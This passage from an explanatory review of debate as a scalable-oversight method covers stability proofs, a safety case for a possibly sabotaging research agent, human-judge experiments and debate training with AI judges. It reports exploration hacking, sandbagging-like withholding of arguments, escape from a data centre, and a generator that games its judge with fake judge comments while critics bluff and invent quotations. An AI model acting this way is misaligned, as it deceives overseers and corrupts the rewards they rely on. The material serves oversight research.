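Bob has avoided losing without knowing where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computing power than hers and produces probabilities she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth.

An honest Alice must also be able to win. Suppose the number is prime, Alice knows that no range contains a factor, and Bob gives the same estimates as before. She gains 0.1 every time she says that 90% is too low. But Bob loses only 0.1 for completely denying a true claim, because he spread his error over ten smaller claims. With a thousand claims, he would lose only 0.001.

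Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors cannot overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most ρε whenever each smaller claim has a probability of error of at most ε. When the conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

Arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence can do better. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. To remove the majority, Bob has to overturn one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. So he must assign each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

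Stability also affects how much training the systems need. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ at each level, so that catching Bob late in the debate outweighs anything he gained earlier. With *d* levels, the systems need on the order of ρ^*d* debates before they get a useful signal. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when it is correct, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from an unstable false one. The protocol can therefore reject true answers, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing by breaking the stability condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could send mathematical claims, which often depend on every step being correct, to software that checks formal proofs, and use debate for claims based on noisier evidence.

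The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't give a usable way to train him, because its method of constructing him needs the correct answers at every step. The bound on Bob's work grows at least eightfold with every extra claim in a split, which comes to a factor of about 69 billion for twelve claims. Stable arguments tend to need many pieces of evidence, so requiring stability conflicts with keeping this bound small. The guarantee also applies only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

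An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. According to the July 2026 revision, three new co-authors found and fixed the error.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a judge's attention a debate needs by counting the bits, or yes-or-no symbols, the judge must read to decide it correctly.

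In their method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the location of one mistake. If there are *s* operations, the judge reads log₂(*s*) bits to find the location, then three more for the operation's two inputs and its claimed result. For a computation with a trillion operations, the judge therefore reads only about 43 bits.

The main theorem shows that a judge can settle every problem an efficient debate can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log(*n*), where *n* is the length of the input. The problems that can be settled this way are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the computer a table of hints, of polynomial length, that depends only on *n*.

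If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 20, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the same figure for checking such an input. A harder problem could require a few times as many, because the constant multiplying log₂(*n*) depends on the problem.

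These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they do not solve the obfuscated-arguments problem. Counting bits also treats every bit as equally easy to judge, but in a safety review, one of the 43 bits might be the answer to a hard question such as "Was this test realistic?"

### When the judge is sometimes wrong

Debaters trained to win could also learn to exploit the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a protocol to guard against this when the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones.

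Alice again argues for a claim and Bob against it. The protocol lets Bob choose a set of questions, up to the fraction ε, and replace the human judge's answers to them with any he likes. Alice can then win only if her argument holds up under the worst possible placement of errors, in which case it also holds up under the judge's real mistakes, wherever they are.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. If Alice's argument depends on a single answer, Bob changes it and wins. If 30 answers all support her and she needs only a majority, he cannot change enough to defeat her.

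The fraction of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions, mostly from that 1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer little protection.

Bob also cannot practically list every answer he would change. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, named Cliff, before the debate begins. For each question he is asked, Cliff says whether he would reject the human answer, then returns to his saved state so that his choices stay consistent. The judge tests him on a sample of questions to check that he does not reject too many. Cliff may need to do a lot of planning in advance, and it is unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

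In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human ones. He also suspected that Bob might have too much power. If Bob can choose his set after learning the topic, he could change the answers to every relevant question, since those questions might be a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Alice would then lose even when she was right.

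Irving offered two ways to set ε. If larger teams with more time and expertise give more accurate answers, researchers can estimate the error rate by comparing those teams' answers with ordinary ones, provided they also know which set of questions matters. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second method "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, and the judge's real error rate could be higher. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, added that judges err more when tired, rushed or manipulated, so the error rate may depend on what the debaters say.

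### Choosing which true claims to make

A debate can reach the right verdict without any false statements and still leave the debaters considerable freedom in choosing which evidence to present. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a system arguing correctly that a bridge is unsafe. It could choose evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause. In the invented deployment case, a system arguing truthfully that a model is unsafe could select the faults that make one team look careless.

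They analysed this mathematically using the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice reports a probability at each step. Suppose she raises every probability slightly if a hidden fact is true and lowers every one slightly if the fact is false. If the changes are small enough, Bob has no grounds to object, and her chance of winning stays almost the same. But the changes also shift the recorded results of the steps, which together reveal more about the hidden fact as the number of steps grows. In the same way, a hundred thousand tosses can reveal that a coin lands heads 51% of the time, though ten cannot.

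As a partial remedy, Bob may also object to Alice's average error over the last *W* steps. Random errors tend to cancel in an average but a consistent bias remains, so the smallest bias he can expose shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*. Over 100 steps, he can catch a bias one tenth as large as he could over one step. Alice wins at most one debate in 150 if her bias is large enough to catch, and at least three in five if she is unbiased and her claim is true. The judge has to check all *W* steps instead of a single step.

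This remedy stops only leans that persist in one direction, so Alice could get around it by varying hers. Holland and colleagues also measured how much information a transcript reveals about the hidden fact, which is different from how far it misleads or persuades a person.

### From an honest debater to a safe system

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

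The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The questions concern facts about AI research and exclude value judgements. "Honest" here means giving correct answers.

The case depends on four claims:

| Claim | Main gap |
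|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can | The agent may deliberately avoid trying some winning strategies |
| An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely | Obfuscated or unstable arguments, or systematic human errors, may reward wrong answers |
| The agent does not become much less accurate in use | The agent may behave differently once training ends |
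| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | A few errors may be enough if the agent chooses them carefully |

The first gap is called exploration hacking. If an agent never uses a good counterargument, training cannot reward it for using one, and people may never learn that the counterargument exists. One possible check is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Bob cannot reduce her reward, he probably wasn't holding back a much better reply. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking.

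To support the second claim, they imagine a process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each one. Running this process would take far too much computation, so debate is meant to reach the same answers by following one path. That requires a proof that debate imitates the full process and separate evidence that the full process finds the truth. The full process might miss some truths because people may be able to recognise them only from long experience, with no step-by-step argument for them. An argument could also mislead by using a word in different senses in different branches, where no single judge would notice.

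For the third claim, the company keeps training the agent while it works, using debates about its answers and actions, so an agent that starts to behave worse is soon penalised as it was before. The company must be able to tolerate some mistakes before each update. The fourth claim concerns how much harm those mistakes can do. Because nobody can tell where the judge fails, the company has to assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and then show that a small number of them could not produce seriously false research, let malicious software out of the data centre or allow the agent to escape.

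The check on the finished paper is stricter. The company uses the paper only if it passes several separate debates, though these add little protection if the same human blind spot affects them all.

The safety case works only if all four claims are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case this way, though they expect better techniques to strengthen it. Their case also does not cover decisions where one mistake could be disastrous, such as the company's choice to release its new model, because retraining the system afterwards would be too late.

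## Do debates help human judges find the truth?

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. To test this, researchers have shown debates to hundreds of human judges. Most results suggest that debates correct more people than they mislead, but the gains are modest. A debater can also win votes by changing how an argument is written, whether or not it is right.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

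The first results were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard reading-comprehension questions with short debates about the answers, but neither one-turn nor two-turn debates made people more accurate.

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI systems also helped human judges in this kind of set-up. Making the debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' accuracy.

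Hiding the text from the judge may make debate look more effective than it is. The judge starts with almost no information, and the debaters can supply it by quoting the story. Suppose the story mentions that the butler left town before the theft. A consultant who accuses the butler can leave that line out, but an opponent in a debate will quote it, and the judge needs no special skill to see why it matters. In some experiments the quotations were also checked against the text, so the judge could rely on them.

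A safety review may contain no such line. The five reviewers in the invented case have all read the same report, and a more capable AI system might understand something about it that it could not make clear to them by quoting the report. The reviewers may also already have opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they must give up something they already believe.

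### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Salman Rahman and colleagues studied such beliefs in 2025, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They compared judges who held mainstream views with judges who were sceptical of them. Debate again did better than consultancy, but each person judged several debates, so one debate could have influenced how they judged the next.

Carro and colleagues showed each person only one debate and chose ten less familiar subjects, including quantum computers and "mirror life" (organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules). They wrote ten pairs of statements on each subject, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

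Participants first gave their view on a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, participants could question a single copy, which argued for the statement the researchers had assigned it. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal to see how often a debate misled people as well as how often it corrected them.

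In all, 507 people took part. Among the 92 who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least this large if debate had no effect, was 0.028 after adjustment for the number of tests. Two other groups also read a debate and gave a verdict before a discussion, so those verdicts provide two more tests of the effect of reading a debate.

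| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Across the three debate groups, the share of people who were right rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate of the effect of debate than the 16 points in the first group, which happened to start much lower than the others. After the debates, 58 people had switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand times.

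People changed their minds more often after a consultancy than after a debate, but they switched to the right answer about as often as to the wrong one. We would expect this if a lone consultant is about as persuasive when it is wrong as when it is right. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate-only group. The consultancy group was small, though, and chance could produce a difference as large as that between its 2.5-point loss and the 10-point gain from debate about one time in ten.

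In the debate-only group, most of the improvement came from people who began with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so even after the debate they chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. Accuracy among people who began with the right general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. They had less room to improve, and neither change was statistically significant on its own.

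One rule of the experiment may have made the truth easier to defend. Each debater had to argue consistently from the general claim behind its statement. The AI system defending the false account of American policy had to maintain that nobody had developed reliable supersonic aircraft, so its opponent could point to Concorde. Without this rule, a dishonest debater could tell a smaller lie that was harder to expose. The questions also depended on facts instead of long chains of reasoning, and no subject experts had checked the statements.

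Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit seems to carry over to related questions, but their evidence is weak. Another 89 people answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same subject. They got 58.4% of the second questions right, compared with 50.6% of the first. The adjusted p-value for doing better than guessing was 1.0. This doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't rule it out either, because adjusting for many tests can raise a moderate p-value to 1.0.

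The researchers argue that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% scored by people who answered the question they had just seen debated. But with groups this small, the real difference could plausibly be 13 points or more in either direction, nearly as large as the gain the researchers hoped had carried over.

### Several people judging the same debate

To find out whether a panel would do better, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read debates on the same question, then worked out how each group would have voted. The majority would have been right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the latter being the best result for any arrangement with human judges. The weighting made little difference, since after the debate the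 weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple majority in 45.

Condorcet's theorem predicts a result close to this. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Human readers of the same debate may therefore share fewer mistakes than AI judges usually do, although the test is too small to confirm this.

Confident verdicts were more often correct. Across the debate-only group and the group that went on to talk with other people, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and little more than a quarter of the verdicts met it. A company could act on the confident verdicts and examine the rest further, but it would have to examine most of the verdicts.

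Discussion after the debate did not help. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Their average confidence still rose, from 66 to 71. In mixed groups, one person talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of partners they had. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76.

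AI judges responded differently to the same debates. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85.3% of the time before the debate and 78.9% afterwards, while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Both had probably met the relevant facts in training, so they had less to learn than people did. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the wrong general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before a debate to 8.1% afterwards, whereas people with wrong general beliefs became more accurate.

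The researchers also had AI judges deliberate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer. This difference was not significant after adjustment, and the judges instructed to hold false beliefs may simply have held them more firmly. The results therefore don't establish that falsehoods are more persuasive than truths, a finding that would remove the main support for debate.

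The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personal backgrounds. Judges in the minority gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and the wrong one 25.8% of the time. The reversal was clearer in panels of seven, where it was statistically significant. The experiment could not separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the invented backgrounds, and it does not show what a human minority would do.

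### Rhetoric that wins votes for either side

In these debates, neither side was told to use misleading rhetoric. A debater trained to win might find that some ways of writing sway people regardless of the facts, which would be a form of judge hacking. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this with four detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both could use only facts from the story, and the 369 human judges saw only the debate.

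The researchers left some debates unaltered. In the others, they rewrote one side's arguments with one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps tying its case back to the picture it gave at the start.
- **Verbosity:** the debater uses many more words and adds an extra supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.
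- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing to the argument.

When the researchers altered the first speaker's arguments, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker. When they altered the second speaker's arguments, only 49.7% did. The average shift towards the altered side was half the gap between these figures, or 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002). When the four techniques were analysed separately, their estimated shifts ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with verbosity the highest, but none was statistically significant. Fewer than 80 people judged debates altered with any one technique.

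In the unaltered debates, however, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, so rewriting that speaker's arguments won it no extra votes. The observed shift came entirely from helping the second speaker. Only 72 people read unaltered debates, so the 70.8% may be too high by chance.

Liu and colleagues also selected their debates in a way that probably increased the effect. They showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated another version. The 8.6 points therefore do not measure the effect of ordinary rhetoric. They may be closer to what a trained debater could achieve, because training would also keep whatever swayed the judge. But the researchers told their debaters which techniques to use, so the experiment does not show that a debater would discover them through training.

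Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, that side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first two stories may simply have been easier. Among judges who explained their choices, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first two stories and 51% and 29% on the other two.

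Judges were poor at noticing the techniques. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate could say afterwards which side had been altered. Those who could chose the altered side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing may have protected them, but they answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Nearly half the people who read an unaltered debate reported seeing biased arguments.

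Experience with judging debates or solving mysteries did not make people more accurate. Confidence did not predict accuracy either, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Weighting votes by confidence slightly helped Carro and colleagues' groups, but there is no reason to expect it to help here. Before relying on confident verdicts, a company would have to check, on similar questions with known answers, that they were more likely to be right.

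Judges may do better in some cases if they focus on physical evidence. In a story about a stolen necklace, the decisive clue was the marks a guest's pointed heels had left in the carpet, but many judges suspected a colonel because his coat had large pockets. Of the judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 85% identified the thief, compared with 25% of the others. But in a story about a missing football player, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and each side's replies before giving a verdict, but they have not tested this.

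### Does persuasion favour the truth?

The findings of Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues are compatible, because a debater can still gain an advantage from the way it writes even if debates bring people closer to the truth on average. Carro and colleagues compared people's verdicts before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues only compared debates with one another. The detective-story judges were right about 52% of the time overall, but nobody knows whether they would have done better or worse without the debates.

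If the rhetoric had the same effect on the science questions and only the side defending the false statement used it, accuracy after a debate would fall from 58.6% to 50.0%, and nearly all of the gain from debate would disappear. If both sides used it equally well, the effects might cancel out. Debate training would give both sides the same reason to learn it, so the outcome would depend on whether such techniques work better for defending the truth than for defending a falsehood.

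Of the 297 people who read an altered debate about the detective stories, 174 chose the altered side and 153 identified the culprit. The altered side was accusing the real culprit in about half of these cases, so it won roughly 60% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. A three-point gap is well within chance for a sample of this size, so these figures show no sign that the techniques helped the right side appreciably more than the wrong one.

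The experiment by Khan and colleagues seems to conflict with this, because more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. The results may differ because of what made the debaters persuasive. When a judge cannot see the text, a debater can become more convincing by finding better quotations. This favours the right answer, because the text usually contains better quotations for it, whereas both sides can use padding and jargon equally easily.

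AI systems can now persuade people more effectively than skilled human speakers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired people with an AI system or a human persuader for a text conversation about a British policy proposal. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ordinary people moved these ratings by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity.

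The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Most later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead depended on how much it could write and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

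These conversations had no opponent, and policy proposals have no known right answers, so the results do not show whether AI persuasion works better for true claims. The conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate. If the AI system that wrote the safety report in the invented case also answered the reviewers' questions, it would be like the lone consultant, highly persuasive and with nobody to contradict it. A human expert who argued against it in writing would be at a disadvantage unless both sides had the same limits on length and speed.

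Two AI debaters would already be equally fast, but without a limit on length, each could gain by making more claims, true or false, than the judge has time to check.

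## Does debate work when the judge is a weaker AI system and the debaters are trained to win?

Training a model through debate takes far more verdicts than people can give. If a training run needed 50,000 verdicts and a person spent ten minutes on each, judging would take one person more than four years of full-time work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about an experiment at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that an AI agent's attempt at a single long task can run to millions of tokens. They expect developers to use current AI systems as judges when training the next generation. People would write the debate rules and audit the results, but not judge each answer.

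AI judges may not respond to debates as people do. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the same debates made one AI judge more accurate and another less accurate. Debaters trained to win may also learn to exploit the judge's flaws, which is known as judge hacking.

### Weak judges and untrained debaters

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When only the debaters could read a text, judges usually did better with debate than unaided, and better still when they read the text themselves.

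When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate than alone, but the gain for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse after a debate.

Kenton and colleagues also had an AI system argue for the answer it believed. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge about as often when wrong as when right. When it faced an opponent, the judge rejected many more wrong answers but also somewhat more right ones. The researchers did not train any models, so the study could not show what debaters would learn from such verdicts.

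### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models on problems that software can mark. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and the two may then exchange more messages. A weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its own solution.

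The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for wrong solutions and another for right ones. The first combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected with the share of its rejections that were justified. The second does the same for right solutions and approvals. A judge therefore cannot score well by approving everything. On one set of logic puzzles, a judge that did so would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.378.

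*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for each pair of models, with the stronger model first.

| Task and models | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
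| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

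Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight, because debate clearly beat consultancy for both logic pairs, for the larger Qwen pair on code and mathematics, and for gpt-oss on mathematics. The five gains in plain accuracy ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. But judges sometimes did worse with consultancy than with no argument at all, because hearing only the proposer's defence led them to approve wrong solutions. In mathematics, the gpt-oss debate beat consultancy only because consultancy did so badly, as the judge scored just as well reading the solution alone as it did with debate.

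Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further replies added almost nothing. Where debate helped on code and logic, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. This matters in training because approving a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it, which is worse than withholding a reward from a right one.

The first study found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the code experiments, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, the smaller Qwen critic was better by less than a point, and neither improved the verdicts. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including those whose debates failed, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

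The judge also had to be capable enough to check what the critic said. Judges that benefited from debate had done their own checking in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts they reached after a debate. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Less capable judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and when they did check, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes. The first study could not show whether either weakness alone was enough to make debate fail, because both appeared in the same two pairs of models.

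Even the judges that benefited may have relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains some of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just approved the critic's view. A critic from the same model family may make this worse, because it and the judge are likely to make the same mistakes.

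One commenter objected that this was not really debate, because the critic was free to agree and had no reason to try to win. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from a more capable adviser that tries to be right, but not what happens when training rewards the adviser for convincing the judge.

### Training debaters on the judge's verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model by having it debate copies of itself about short stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on earlier verdicts by people, and it saw only the passages of each story that the debaters quoted. They rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the debate. As the debater trained, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.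 Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement.

Much of debate's advantage came from letting the judge see both sides. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two separately written cases, one for each answer, most of the difference between debate and ordinary consultancy disappeared. The debaters could also win by finding better quotations from the story, which was hidden from the judge.

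Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, removed that advantage. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, where the judge could see everything except the debaters' private reasoning:

1. One copy of the model, the generator, receives a problem. It reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
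2. Another copy, the critic, reads the problem and the solution. It also reasons in private, then writes a short critique.
3. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads all the visible text and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes accepting its answer, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes accept it, the generator receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
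5. The training software adjusts the model to make high-reward solutions and critiques more likely. The judge stays "frozen", meaning that nothing it sees changes it.

The same model learns to be both generator and critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training, a developer would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whether or not it is right. The critic may even lie, as long as the pressure from its arguments leads the generator to write correct solutions.

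The researchers never used the true answers in debate training, only to measure accuracy. They also trained a generator with the same judge but no critic, and another that earned its reward by matching the true answers. On problems outside the training set, peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between training with an unaided judge and training with the answers:

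(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45, or 45%

The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Why steadiness matters more than the peak

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, even though its reward kept rising. The generator had learned to exploit the judge by using an authoritative tone, calling some problems flawed, and adding comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

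Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number of right answers that it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

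Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is 0.63. If the generator then learns to get 25 of the 30 wrong answers accepted, its average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.90, although it solves no more problems than before. The judge's coefficient falls to 0.15.

On a task with no answer key, a developer would see only the rising reward and couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they could easily train for too long and end up with a worse model. With a critic, accuracy rose to its peak and stayed close to it, and the judge's coefficient held up for much longer. A developer who stopped at an arbitrary point would therefore lose much less accuracy.

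Some of this steadiness may have come from slower training. The researchers made each adjustment to the model a quarter of the usual size to keep debate training stable, and only half of the examples trained the generator. The generator may therefore have had less chance to learn tricks in the same number of steps.

Two simpler remedies did not work. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the generator learned to hack the judge even faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the subsequent decline steeper.

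The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed more, inventing quotations and claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply to the critique raised accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that replies added nothing, perhaps because their critic had no incentive to bluff.

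### Critics that exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a similar one by Wells and colleagues, which had a less reassuring result. The generator became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to win with harsh, unfounded criticism, so the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then denounced it in its final message.

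A generator can still improve under such a judge. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most right answers, but it still rewards them four times as often as wrong ones. But if a generator has learned to fool the judge, the judge might accept 95% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones, which leaves the generator almost no incentive to be right. A critic that fools the judge may therefore do less damage than a generator that does, unless the critic wins so often that the judge accepts almost no right answers either.

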